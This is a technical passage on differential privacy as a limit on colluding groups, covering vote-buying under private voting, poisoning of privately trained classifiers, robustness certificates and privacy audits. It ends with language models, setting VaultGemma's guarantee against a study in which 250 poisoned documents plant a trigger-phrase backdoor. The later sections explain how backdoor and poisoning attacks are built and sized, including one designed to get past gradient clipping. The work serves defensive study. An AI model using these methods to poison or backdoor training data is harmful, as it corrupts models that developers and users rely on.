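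Because of the noise, the less popular model sometimes wins. *Intro to Differential Privacy for Game Theorists, and Digital Goods Auctions* (Roth, 2014) proves that with m options, the probability that the winner's score is more than (2/ε) × (ln m + t) below the best score is at most e^(−t). At ε = 0.1 with two models, the winner is within 74 votes of the top at least 95% of the time. With 1,000 models, the margin is 198 votes. Neither figure depends on how many people vote, so the shortfall matters little in a large electorate.

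### What colluding voters can gain

McSherry and Talwar proposed this method for mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules under which self-interested people have reason to report honestly. A report is a dominant strategy if no other report would serve the person better, whatever everyone else does. They prove that under ε-DP, telling the truth is close to a dominant strategy, because anyone whose payoff lies between 0 and 1 can raise their expected payoff by at most e^ε − 1 by lying. At ε = 0.1, that is about 0.105.

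They prove the payoff form of the kε rule for groups. The payoff can be the sum of what all the members receive, so payments between members don't change the limit.

Many rules that reward honesty have no such protection against groups. In a Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, and nobody can gain by lying alone. Suppose three bidders value a painting at $100, $90 and $40. If they bid honestly, the winner pays $90. If the second bidder agrees to bid nothing, the winner pays $40, and the two can share the $50 saved. McSherry and Talwar describe private mechanisms as "automatically resilient to coalitions", but the guarantee in their theorem weakens as the coalition grows. For 25 voters at ε = 0.1, the theorem allows the joint payoff to grow twelvefold.

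Roth cautions that the payoffs must also be non-negative. Suppose a voter gains 1 if B wins and loses 1 if A wins, and the vote is tied. Switching her vote from A to B raises her expected payoff from 0 to 0.05, which can't be expressed as a factor because 0 times any factor is still 0. Measuring payoffs from the worst outcome solves the problem, since the payoffs become 0 and 2 and the expected payoff rises from 1 to 1.05.

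In a vote between two models, nobody gains by lying, because voting for the model you prefer always helps it. The 25 switchers would need some other motive, such as money. Suppose each of them prefers A and values having A instead of B at $1,000, while the firm that built B earns $100,000 if B wins. If the firm and these voters form a coalition, their expected joint payoff is about $30,700 when the voters are honest and $62,500 when all 25 switch. The payoff roughly doubles, which is well within the twelvefold limit.

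The firm can buy these votes cheaply. Switching one vote changes B's chance by at most 2.5 percentage points, so a voter's own switch lowers her expected payoff by at most $25, and she gains by accepting $30 whatever the others do. The firm spends $750 and raises its expected earnings by about $42,400. But when all 25 accept, A's chance falls by 42 points, and each of them loses an expected $424 in return for $30. In an ordinary majority vote, one voter's switch could lose her the full $1,000, so her vote would cost much more to buy.

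Privacy does make the deal harder to enforce. The winning model reveals almost nothing about how any one person voted, so the firm can't use the result to check that a voter voted as agreed. It would need other proof, such as a screenshot of her ballot.

### When everyone has a small reason to lie

Kobbi Nissim, Rann Smorodinsky and Moshe Tennenholtz raised a more basic objection in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*. A private mechanism makes lying nearly as good as telling the truth, and sometimes strictly better.

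Their example is a seller of a digital product that costs nothing to copy. Each buyer values it at slightly more than 0.5 or slightly more than 1, and the seller chooses between a price of 0.5 and a price of 1. The exponential mechanism picks the price, scoring each option by the revenue it would earn if the buyers' reported values were true. Buyers can purchase at the chosen price regardless of what they reported. Claiming the low value makes the low price more likely and has no downside, so every buyer should claim it. If all of them actually have the high value, the seller will probably charge 0.5 and earn half of what was possible.

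With 1,000 such buyers and ε = 0.1, the first person to lie gains less than a trillionth of the higher price. If all 1,000 lie, each saves 0.5. Each has a reason to lie whatever the others do, so they don't need to plan this or even know one another. The theorem gives the seller no useful bound here, since kε is 100. Xiao (2011), in *Is privacy compatible with truthfulness?*, likewise argues that some existing private mechanisms fail to encourage honest reports, and that the data they collect may be false as a result.

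Roth's answer is to make part of the result depend on each person's own report. The mechanism still chooses one price privately, but the seller accepts only buyers who claimed to value the product at that price or more. Someone who falsely claims the low value therefore can't buy the product when the price is 1. The price is almost always 1 when most buyers are honest, so lying alone is a bad idea. A large enough group can still profit. If 500 of the 1,000 buyers claim the low value, the two prices become equally likely. A buyer in the group who values the product at 1.2 then has an even chance of saving 0.5 and an even chance of losing the 0.2 she would have gained by buying at 1, so she benefits on average.

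### A lottery that makes lying costly

Nissim and colleagues propose a more general remedy. The organiser usually runs the private mechanism, but with a small probability q picks an outcome at random instead and holds each person to the choice that would suit them if their report were true. In the pricing example, a buyer who claimed the low value can't buy if the random price is 1, even if she would like to.

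A lie gains less than 2ε under the private mechanism, for ε below 1. Under the random one it loses at least p × γ on average, where γ is the smallest loss from being held to a false report and p is the lowest probability of any random outcome needed to expose a lie. Honesty is therefore the best policy when

q × p × γ ≥ 2ε.

Suppose buyers value the product at 0.7 or 1.2 and the random price is 0.5 or 1 with equal probability. A price of 1 penalizes both kinds of lie. A high-value buyer who claimed the low value misses a purchase that would have gained her 0.2, and a low-value buyer who claimed the high value overpays by 0.3. So p is 0.5 and γ is 0.2. At ε = 0.001, the seller needs to use the random price in 2% of cases. At ε = 0.1, the formula would require a q of 2, which is impossible. The remedy therefore needs a small ε, but the private mechanism then needs many participants to choose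 well. With enough participants, the total loss from both parts shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

The proof covers one person lying while everyone else's reports stay fixed. Combining it with McSherry and Talwar's group result gives a rough estimate for coalitions. At ε = 0.001, 25 buyers who lie together can each gain at most e^0.025 − 1, or about 0.025. Using the random price in about a quarter of cases would be enough to deter them. That is a lot of random pricing to deter 25 people in a market that may need many thousands of buyers to work at all.

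Bribes are harder to deter because the lottery does not penalize whoever pays them. In the vote between models, the developer could skip the count with probability q and give each voter the model she voted for. At q = 5%, a voter who prefers A but sold her vote would lose another $50 on average. The firm could cover this by paying each of the 25 voters $75, or $1,875 in all, and would still expect to earn about $40,000 more. To make the bribe unprofitable, the developer would have to skip the count more than 60% of the time.

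The lottery also deters false reports only from people who care which result they themselves receive. A coalition that wants to change the outputs a model gives other people loses nothing when its members must accept results based on their false reports.

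## Classifiers trained on partly poisoned data

A classifier sorts inputs into classes, as the firm's model does with résumés. Data poisoning means changing or adding training data to alter the resulting model. A training record has no fixed effect on a classifier's answers, unlike a rating in an average, so researchers have measured the effect of poisoning by attacking classifiers trained with differential privacy. They have also used the group privacy theorem to certify answers that no coalition of a given size could change.

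### Attacks on small private models

In 2019, Ma and colleagues proposed DP as a general defence against poisoning. Under their theorem, k altered records can divide the attacker's average shortfall from its aim by at most e^(kε) when δ = 0, so halving the shortfall at ε = 0.1 takes at least seven altered records. If the attacker simply wants worse predictions, the expected error can grow by at most the same factor.

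Experiments on two kinds of private learner tested how close a real attack could come to the limit set by group differential privacy. Output perturbation trains a model as usual and then adds noise to the finished parameters. Objective perturbation adds a random term to the error that training tries to minimise. Both suit small models such as logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no class. The attacker knows all the data and how the learner works, but not what noise it will draw. The attack selects k records and adjusts them step by step to bring the trained model closer, on average over the noise, to the attacker's goal. Every value stays within the range the learner accepts.

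In one test at ε = 0.1, the attacker tried to move a model trained on 317 artificial data points towards a chosen set of parameters. Altering 10 points left the average cost at 3.43, which Ma and colleagues did not consider a significant reduction. Altering all 317 reduced it to 1.20, whereas the theorem would have allowed it to fall by a factor of nearly 60 trillion.

Noise explains part of this difference. When the researchers used data from which ordinary training produces exactly the target parameters, the private learner's average cost was still 2.12, because the noise scattered its models around the target. Even an attacker who controls every record doesn't control the noise, and a bound that depends only on k and ε can't show how much scatter remains.

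Ma and colleagues then used real records from 310 orthopaedic patients. They picked a cluster of ten patients with abnormal spines and tried to make the model classify them as normal. At ε = 0.1, altering up to 100 records brought the average loss on those ten below 0.69, the loss of a model that gives both classes even odds. Predictions had therefore shifted towards normal, although we can't tell from an average loss how many of the trained models misclassified the patients. In a second test, at ε = 1, altering 100 of 1,598 red wine records (about 6.3%) moved the predicted quality of one of the worst wines towards the top of the scale.

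The attack fell short of the theorem's limit in all these tests, but with 100 altered points the gap narrowed as the researchers raised ε from 0.1 to 0.5.

### Certifying a single answer

When a doctor relies on the model's answer for one patient, a poisoning certificate can sometimes show that a coalition could not have changed that answer.

Suppose the model gives each class a score between 0 and 1, and the scores add up to 1. Let F_A be the leading class's expected score, averaged over many training runs on clean data, and let F_B be the runner-up's. Write F_A′ and F_B′ for the same averages after a coalition has changed k records. The scores are payoffs between 0 and 1, so with δ = 0 the theorem gives

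F_A′ ≥ e^(−kε) · F_A and F_B′ ≤ e^(kε) · F_B.

Class A must stay ahead if the lowest possible F_A′ is above the highest possible F_B′, that is, if e^(−kε) · F_A > e^(kε) · F_B. Taking logarithms gives

k < ln(F_A / F_B) / (2ε).

If F_A is 0.90, F_B is 0.05 and ε is 0.5, the right-hand side is ln(18), or 2.89, so the certificate covers two records. At ε = 0.1 it would cover fourteen. Only the runner-up needs to be compared with the top class, because the upper limit on the runner-up's score also holds for every class with a lower score.

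This formula is simple but looser than necessary, because it ignores that the scores add up to 1. The theorem also limits the total score of all the classes other than A. That total starts at 0.10 and can grow by a factor of at most e^(kε). With three records at ε = 0.5, it can reach at most 0.45, which leaves A with at least 0.55. The same model, with the same privacy budget, can therefore be certified for three records instead of two.

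The certificate applies to averages over training runs, and a developer who trains only once gets less from it. Suppose the model answers A in 90% of runs, and altering three records could lower that share to 55%. A would still be the most common answer, but the chance that a single trained model gives some other answer could rise from 10% to 45%.

To use the full certificate, a developer has to train many models on the same data and combine their answers. Each run weakens contributors' privacy. Adding up the ε of 1,000 models at ε = 0.63 gives a total of 630, which guarantees contributors almost no privacy if the developer releases the combined scores. The certificate remains valid because it relies on the ε of each separate run. The number of runs affects only how accurately the developer can estimate F_A and F_B.

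### How many attackers the certificates cover

Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, calculated such certificates for federated learning, where users train copies of a model on their own devices and send only the updates to a server. The server clips each user's update and adds noise to the sum, so the privacy unit is a whole user.

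The easiest task was telling handwritten zeros from ones, using MNIST images divided among 200 users. At ε = 0.63, the models classified 97% of clean test images correctly, and the certificates covered at most about four dishonest users, or 2% of the total. That maximum applies to the images on which the models were most confident, while other images had smaller certificates or none.

Much of this low ceiling comes from δ. With only 200 users, Xie and colleagues set δ at 0.0029, far above the values common with large datasets. Their formula for a positive δ is

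k < ln[(F_A · (e^ε − 1) + δ) / (F_B · (e^ε − 1) + δ)] / (2ε).

Even if the models were always certain, with F_A = 1 and F_B = 0, the right-hand side would be only 4.5, so a better classifier couldn't have raised the certificate above four users at this budget. With two classes, however, A stays ahead as long as B's expected score is below one half, and applying the theorem directly to that condition raises the limit to seven users.

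With δ = 0.00001, the formula's ceiling is 46 records at ε = 0.1, six at ε = 1 and one at ε = 8. Each ceiling is half the group size at which the δ term in the group privacy theorem reaches 1.

Adding noise enlarges the certificate only up to a point, because it lowers ε but also makes the models less accurate and less confident, which brings F_A and F_B closer together. For each task, Xie and colleagues found that the certificates covered the most attackers at a middle value of ε, about 0.63 for the digits, 0.15 for telling aeroplanes from birds in small photographs, and 0.22 for judging whether tweets were positive or negative. Certificates also covered fewer attackers when data differed more between users, again because the models became less confident.

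The certificates covered far more images when the privacy unit was a user instead of a single image. At an ε of about 0.4 on the digits, Xie and colleagues report certificates for about five users under user-level DP, slightly more than the maximum of four they give elsewhere. Those five users held about 1,250 images in total. Under item-level DP at a similar ε, the certificates covered about twelve images. The comparison is rough, because the item-level experiment divided the data among ten users instead of 200, but it shows that an item-level certificate offers little protection against people who each supply hundreds of records.

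In *Enhancing the Antidote*, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2023) trained 1,000 models on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 60,000 small pictures of clothing, using DP-SGD with noise of σ = 3. They report that 52% of test images were classified correctly, with a certificate that adding or removing up to 80 training images (0.13% of the set) would not change the answer. The other defences they tried reached at most 27%.

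This result depends on a new theorem about groups of records, which appears to understate their combined effect. Its bound grows with the chance that a batch contains at least one poisoned record, but not with the number of poisoned records in the batch. If every batch contained the whole dataset, the bound would be the same for one poisoned record as for a thousand, even though clipped gradients add up within a batch.

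The error may be small in this experiment. With an average of 128 images per batch, only about 1.3% of batches would contain two or more of the 80 poisoned images. But a certificate also has to allow for those batches, so the figure of 80 needs checking with a method that counts every poisoned record in a batch, such as Ganesh's group accounting.

### Backdoors against clipping and noise

Experiments with known attacks can show how much protection private training provides beyond what a certificate guarantees. Many use backdoors, which are patterns that make a model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever they appear, while the model behaves normally on everything else. The applicants' formatting tag works the same way.

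In federated experiments by Xie and colleagues, some users added a small triangle to images and gave those images the wrong label. Other attackers swapped labels without adding a pattern, or divided the triangle into pieces among themselves. Some also multiplied their updates by 50 or 100 before sending them to the server, which would normally let a few users outweigh everyone else. Under user-level DP, neither the multiplication nor the choice of attack made much difference, because the server clipped every update to the same maximum length.

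The damage came close to the maximum the theorem allows when there were few attackers, but fell well short of it when there were more. In the photograph task, Xie and colleagues tested up to ten attackers among 200 users and found that combining the answers of many private models worked about as well as, and sometimes better than, six methods designed to filter out suspicious updates or reduce their weight. A single private model may do worse because it lacks this averaging.

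Attacks designed for ordinary training can make DP look stronger than it is. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea, 2020) describes earlier work by Sanghyun Hong and co-authors, who found that DP-SGD held up well against the poisoning attacks then in the literature. Jagielski and his co-authors found that one standard type of those attacks, a backdoor such as a white square in the corner of an image, relies on examples with very large gradients, which clipping shrinks. On a reduced version of Fashion-MNIST, clipping greatly weakened this backdoor even without added noise, when training has no privacy guarantee.

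They then designed an attack that clipping would weaken less. It finds a direction in which the clean data hardly varies and places a poisoned example there. Because ordinary examples push the model very little in that direction, even a small push stands out. The attack gives this example the label to which the model assigns the lowest probability and inserts k identical copies. A coalition with enough knowledge of the data could do the same, so an experiment that uses only standard backdoors may underestimate how far k records can steer a model.

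### Using poisoned records to measure ε

Jagielski and colleagues used their attack mainly to measure privacy, by running the group privacy theorem in reverse. If k records raise the probability of some outcome from p₀ to p₁, and δ = 0, the true ε must satisfy

ε ≥ ln(p₁/p₀) / k.

Suppose inserting four records raises the share of models that fail some test from 10% to 60%. This is a sixfold increase, so the true ε is at least ln(6)/4, or about 0.45. This kind of measurement is called a privacy audit.

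For each audit, they trained 500 models on clean data and 500 on poisoned data to choose a test, which checked whether a model's score on the poisoned example exceeded some threshold. They then trained another 500 of each to estimate how likely each kind was to exceed the threshold, and reported a lower limit on ε with 99% confidence. They repeated this with one, two, four and eight poisoned records and kept the highest limit.

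A small neural network trained on shopping records had a proved ε of 4 and a measured ε of at least 0.46, nearly nine times lower. An older method, which tries to guess whether particular records were in the training data, gave only 0.04. The table shows the results for small networks trained on two classes of Fashion-MNIST. Training normally starts from random parameters, but an auditor can start every run from the same ones, which makes the effect of the poisoned records easier to see.

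| Proved ε | Highest measured ε, same starting parameters | Measured ε, usual random start, across three clipping lengths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.06 to 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.10 to 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.08 to 0.54 |
| 8 | 1.90 | 0.07 to 0.53 |
| 16 | 2.43 | 0.13 to 0.72 |
| No noise, so no limit | 4.54 | 0.10 to 0.79 |

The value of 4.54 is the highest that 500 runs can establish. It means a single poisoned record was enough for the test to separate the two groups of models perfectly.

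The true ε lies between the measured and proved values. Better accounting might lower the proved value, and a better attack might raise the measured one. Jagielski and colleagues note that earlier advances in accounting had reduced the proved ε of DP-SGD more than a thousandfold compared with the simplest analysis. Their audits rule out another improvement on that scale. For example, at a proved ε of 8, an analysis that must cover fixed starting parameters could reduce ε by at most a factor of about four.

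Even on the most optimistic reading, these results imply little protection against coalitions. If the true ε for the shopping records were 0.46 instead of 4, the rule of thumb of 1/ε would give about two records instead of less than one. A developer can't rely on that improvement, because a measured ε reflects only what one attack achieved on one dataset.

A low measured ε also doesn't mean that the poisoned records had little combined effect. The calculation divides by k, so even if eight records separated the two groups of models perfectly, the audit would report only 4.54/8, or about 0.57. A value of 0.46 is therefore compatible with eight records that almost always change the model detectably. But, as with the published average, a detectable change may be too small to achieve the coalition's goal.

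The clipping length affected the measured ε even when the proved ε stayed the same. With a proved ε of 8 and the usual random start, raising the clipping length from 0.5 to 2 increased the measured ε from 0.07 to 0.53. Accuracy on the training data was between 96% and 98% in every setting, so the difference could not be detected from accuracy. The proved ε doesn't depend on the clipping length because DP-SGD increases the noise in the same proportion. Two developers could therefore report the same proved ε and similar accuracy while their models differ in how easily a few records can influence them.

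Later research supports this conclusion. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) describes work showing that models with the same formal guarantee can leak very different amounts of information, depending on their training settings. It also describes audits that need only one or two training runs, which makes them practical for models too expensive to train hundreds of times.

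*A General Framework for Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2022) describes audits of DP-SGD in which the attacker sets the gradients directly, and so has more power than one who can only supply training examples. A coalition of applicants who submit résumés couldn't do this, because the firm computes the gradients. But in federated learning, users who control their own devices can send any update they like, so a developer should compare them with the stronger attacker.

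## Language models trained and fine-tuned with DP-SGD

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. They pre-train it to predict text from a very large collection, much of it from the web, then fine-tune it on a smaller collection, such as a company's emails. They can use DP-SGD at either stage, but its guarantee covers only the data from stages where they use it. They divide the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and one record is usually a sequence of tokens up to some maximum length.

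### Budgets for training and fine-tuning

Most private training of language models has been fine-tuning. Ganesh and Charles (2025) give two reasons in *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy*: DP requires more computation, which may make private pre-training impractical, and fine-tuning data is more likely to be sensitive.

The usual privacy budgets go back to 2021. That year, Yu, Naik and colleagues fine-tuned several sizes of GPT-2 at ε = 6.8 in *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models*, and *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* reported strong results at ε = 3 and ε = 8. *KnowledgeSG* (2024) uses ε = 8 with δ = 1/N, where N is the number of training examples, and cites earlier work that found similar values in products from Apple and Google.

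Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024) used larger privacy units in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on emails from the energy company Enron, treating each sender's emails as one unit, and on book summaries, treating all the summaries of a book as one unit. The table assumes δ = 0.00001 for their experiments. Its last column gives the largest group size k for which the δ term is below 1, since the basic theorem excludes nothing once that term reaches 1.

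| Training | Privacy unit | Data | ε | δ | Largest k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *VaultGemma*, pre-training | Sequence of 1,024 tokens | 13 trillion tokens | 2 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 12 |
| Chua and colleagues, emails | Sender | 240,173 emails, about 18,200 senders | 0.5, 1, 3 or 8 | 10⁻⁵ (assumed) | 22, 12, 4 or 2 |
| Chua and colleagues, summaries | Book | 9,600 summaries, about 184 books | 0.5, 1, 3 or 8 | 10⁻⁵ (assumed) | 22, 12, 4 or 2 |
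| *KnowledgeSG*, fine-tuning | Example | N examples | 8 | 1/N | 2, for N from 3,000 to 8 million |
| Yu and colleagues, fine-tuning | Example | DART, a text-generation dataset | 6.8 | 10⁻⁵ | 2 |

At the budgets common in fine-tuning, the theorem therefore covers coalitions of at most two records. Two records can contain far more text if each holds all of one sender's emails instead of a single email. Half of the Enron senders wrote no more than two emails, but one wrote 5,049. Under an item-level guarantee, which treats each email as a record, that sender alone would be a coalition of size 5,049.

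Stricter budgets reduce accuracy, by amounts that vary greatly with the data. Chua and colleagues measured accuracy by perplexity, which is roughly the number of plausible tokens at each step, so lower is better. On the emails, their better method reached 28.3 at ε = 8 and 33.4 at ε = 1, compared with about 18.6 without noise. Moving from ε = 8 to ε = 1 would raise the largest coalition whose influence is limited from two senders to twelve, but would also increase perplexity by about five points.

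On the book summaries, the same change raised perplexity only from 27.0 to 27.3, compared with 24.1 without noise. Most of the increase over 24.1 came from training privately at all, so a developer with similar data might as well choose the stricter budget. With only 184 books, though, the model may have learned little from them at either setting.

### One user as a small coalition

A user who contributes several records poses the same mathematical problem as a coalition, because the developer has to limit the combined effect of those records. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy* (Charles, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) compares two solutions. *Privacy Amplification by Structured Subsampling for Deep Differentially Private Time Series Forecasting* (2025) notes that Chua and colleagues study the same solutions under different names.

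With example-level sampling, the developer keeps at most b records from each user and runs ordinary DP-SGD, adding enough noise that the guarantee holds for any group of b records. With user-level sampling, the developer draws a random batch of users and clips each user's averaged gradient.

Example-level sampling needs a good estimate of the combined effect of b records. Ganesh and Charles report that earlier calculations led to orders of magnitude more noise than necessary. In those calculations, a user's ε grew exponentially with b, but in their exact calculation it grows almost in proportion to b. This improvement made example-level sampling practical for language models.

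They fine-tuned a model with 350 million parameters on Stack Overflow questions and answers and on news articles. Both methods improved on the pre-trained model, and user-level sampling usually did better. Chua and colleagues found little difference on the Enron emails, where at ε = 8 the perplexity was 28.3 for user-level sampling and 28.5 for the alternative.

With example-level sampling, the exact calculation can also cover several users at once by treating their records as one group. Ten users with at most b records each form a group of up to 10b records.

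Charles and colleagues published a later version of their work in 2025, with a title that emphasizes fixed compute budgets. Other research uses different privacy units. For example, *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) protects individual prompts, so a person who writes fifty prompts controls fifty units.

### Counting the coalition's records in each batch

The basic theorem overstates a coalition's influence on DP-SGD partly because it ignores how rarely the coalition's records meet. If each record enters a batch with probability q, the number J of the coalition's k records in that batch follows a binomial distribution:

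Pr[J = j] = (k choose j) · q^j · (1 − q)^(k−j).

If each record enters a batch independently with probability q, a batch contains an average of qk of a coalition's k records. With nine records and q = 1/100, about 91.4% of batches contain none of them, 8.3% contain exactly one, and 0.3% contain two or more. All nine appear together in one batch in 10^18. The generic conversion from a one-record privacy guarantee to a k-record guarantee can't use these probabilities.

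Ganesh showed how to calculate the group's privacy curve directly:

1. Assume the worst case, in which the coalition's J clipped gradients all point the same way and push the sum by J × C.
2. Measure the result of a training step along that direction, in units of C. Without the coalition, the noise gives a bell curve centred at 0 with standard deviation σ. With it, the result follows a mixture of bell curves centred at 0, 1, 2 and so on up to k, weighted by the binomial probabilities.
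3. For every possible result, compare its probability density with and without the coalition. The logarithm of that ratio is the privacy loss for the step.
4. Combine the distributions of this loss over all T steps, and calculate δ for each value of ε.

Ganesh proves that no dataset can give a worse result under the same settings, and he constructs a simple training problem that gives exactly this result. Improving on it would therefore require further assumptions, or an observer who sees only the finished model. He conjectures that hiding the intermediate models makes little or no difference for neural networks in general.

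The calculation above assumes batches of varying size. If every batch has the same size, a coalition's record replaces an honest one and can change the sum by up to 2C. The developer then needs about twice as much noise for nearly the same group guarantee.

### How many more records the exact calculation covers

Ganesh tested the method on a common setting for image classifiers, with 2,000 steps, q = 1/100, σ = 1 and δ = 0.000001. TensorFlow Privacy, a standard software library, returned an infinite ε for groups of nine or more records because of a numerical failure. Keeping δ at 0.000001 for the whole group required a one-record guarantee with a far smaller δ. If the one-record ε is about 3, the rounded formula gives a δ of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹, which is too small for the library to handle reliably.

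The direct calculation gives a finite ε for nine records, close to nine times the one-record value. In this setting, the group's ε grows at least in proportion to the group size k, and the growth stays nearly proportional even when ε reaches about 50.

A finite ε can still be useless. Nine times 3 is 27, and e^27 is more than 500 billion. The whole privacy curve is again more informative, and a standard approximation for it is

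μ_k ≈ k · q · √(T · (e^(1/σ²) − 1)).

The last factor measures how clearly one clipped gradient stands out from the noise in a single step. The approximation works best when two of the coalition's records rarely share a batch. In Ganesh's setting, μ is about 0.59 for one record. By this more careful calculation, a coalition would need eight or nine records to raise an outcome's probability from one in a million to one half, compared with five under the basic theorem.

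Jiang and colleagues obtained a larger gain over a different conversion, the one for Rényi DP. Like concentrated DP, Rényi DP limits averages of the probability ratio. The usual rule for groups rounds the group size k up to a power of two and triples the privacy loss each time the group doubles, so the loss grows roughly as k^1.58. Using the binomial count instead reduced the required noise by a factor that grows roughly as k^0.58. For 64 records, k^0.58 is about 11, which fits their report of more than tenfold reductions in several practical settings.

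The gain also depends on how the developer set up the training. In *Optimal group privacy for dp-sgd*, Mahloujifar, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2025) found that two combinations of sampling rate and noise can give the same (ε, δ) for one record but significantly different guarantees for groups. A developer who wants to limit coalitions should therefore publish the sampling rate, noise and number of steps as well as (ε, δ).

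With any of these methods, the effects of a coalition's records can still add up. Doubling the coalition roughly doubles μ as long as its records seldom share a batch, and exact accounting only lowers the starting value of μ.

### VaultGemma's limit of twelve sequences

Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model, in September 2025. Its guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google drew its batches at random and used a privacy accountant designed for that sampling method. Chua and colleagues trained on shuffled data but calculated ε as if each batch were an independent random draw, so their reported ε values may be too low.

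For VaultGemma, the δ term in the basic theorem stays below 1 when

k < ln(1 + (e² − 1)/(1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰)) / 2 ≈ 12.4.

The theorem therefore sets no limit on the influence of 13 or more sequences. Twelve sequences hold 12,288 tokens, or about 9,000 English words. If a coalition changes text already in the data, the theorem limits its influence only up to six sequences, because *VaultGemma* defines neighbouring datasets by replacing a sequence with a blank one, so each change counts as two replacements.

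A web page can also count as several units. Google joined short documents together and split others across sequences so that every sequence was full. A page of 1,024 tokens, or about 750 words, would usually fall across two sequences. Google also included some documents up to seven times, although for most sources the number was below three, and the guarantee counts repeated sequences as separate units. Seven copies of that page could touch 14 sequences, so that page alone could exceed the theorem's limit.

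The exact method gives a much better result here. Each of the 100,000 training steps used about 518,000 sequences, with σ = 0.614. Thirteen trillion tokens would fill about 12.7 billion sequences, but if Google set δ to 1/N, as *KnowledgeSG* does, there were only about nine billion. The smaller number is the more cautious assumption, and it gives a sampling rate of about 1 in 17,600 and a μ of about 0.065 for one sequence.

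By this estimate, one sequence can change the probability of any outcome by at most about 2.6 percentage points, whereas ε = 2 alone would allow 76. The bound from the reported ε is much looser because it has to hold except with a probability of about one in ten billion. It mainly reflects steps in which an extreme draw of noise makes one sequence's presence unusually obvious, and almost no training run would contain such a step.

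The estimate also shows how large the difference that Mahloujifar and colleagues describe can be. Under the basic theorem, seven sequences could raise an outcome's probability from one in a million to one half. It would take 15 if VaultGemma had a Gaussian curve through its reported budget, and it takes roughly 75 with the model's actual noise and approximate sampling rate. The limit weakens sooner for outcomes near even odds. Twelve sequences could shift a probability by about 30 percentage points, and 50 sequences could shift one by nearly 90.

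VaultGemma is less capable than a model trained without DP. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it scores 11%, compared with 40% for a Gemma 3 model of the same size. Google describes models trained privately with current methods as comparable to non-private models from about five years earlier. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) is about another possible drawback, an increase in false statements.

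Google also tested VaultGemma for memorisation by giving it 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checking whether it continued with the next 50. Google detected no exact or approximate copying, though it did detect some in every earlier Gemma model. This is good evidence that single texts leave little trace in VaultGemma, but the test didn't involve groups of texts written to teach the model the same behaviour.

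### How 250 documents compare

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) measured how many such documents an attacker needs when a model is trained without DP. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, wanted to know whether an attacker needs a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of documents.

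The researchers pre-trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The main runs used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text. With three runs of each combination, they trained 72 models.

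Using 250 documents reliably created the backdoor at every model size, but 100 were not enough at any size. The researchers measured success by how much the phrase raised the perplexity of the model's output. A rise of 50 already meant visibly damaged text, and with 250 documents the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

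Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that made a partly trained model switch from English to German. Its success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The attack needed more examples when many of them shared a batch, possibly because learning the behaviour takes a certain number of separate training steps. Further training on clean text slowly weakened this backdoor. In fine-tuning experiments with another model, the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data.

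Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, which earlier work found harder to instil than gibberish. But if attackers need only a fixed number of documents, a strict enough privacy guarantee could in principle cover the whole attack, because it limits the influence of a fixed number of records.

VaultGemma's guarantee is far from that point. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000 tokens, 34 times as many as twelve sequences. If Google's method had split them at arbitrary points, each would have touched 2.6 sequences on average, for a total of about 660. Even the failed attack with 100 documents would have touched about 260.

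This comparison covers only sizes, because Souly and colleagues trained all their models without DP. VaultGemma might withstand 250 such documents, since clipping reduces the influence of examples with unusually large gradients and the model seems to retain little from individual texts. Testing this would require training private models on poisoned data.

The noise alone would not necessarily hide the documents. During training, 660 sequences would enter batches a total of about 3,800 times, so they could push the model at most 3,800 clipping lengths in one direction. The accumulated noise in that direction has a standard deviation of about 194 clipping lengths. In practice, the sequences' gradients would not all point the same way, and other training data might push back, but the privacy guarantee doesn't depend on either.

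To guarantee that 660 sequences together could change any probability by no more than about 38 percentage points, which corresponds to μ = 1 for the whole group, Google would need about 20 times as much noise with the same data, batch size and number of steps.

Larger batches could offset the noise, but each sequence would then appear in more batches, cancelling most of the benefit. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025), whose results guided VaultGemma's design, treats the number of records as a budget, alongside compute and privacy. Google would need roughly 20 times as many training sequences for the guarantee to cover a group of 660 sequences without increasing the noise relative to batch size at each step.

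### Influence through the pre-training data

Fine-tuning with DP-SGD does not limit a coalition's influence through the pre-training data, because the guarantee compares two fine-tuning runs that start from the same pre-trained model and differ only in their fine-tuning records.

Suppose a coalition publishes 250 web pages that plant a backdoor during ordinary pre-training, and a company then fine-tunes the model on its customers' emails at ε = 1. The web pages don't count towards k, because the privacy guarantee covers only the emails. It limits how much each customer can change the chance that the finished model still has the backdoor. The guarantee can hold even if that chance is 95% with or without a given customer's emails.

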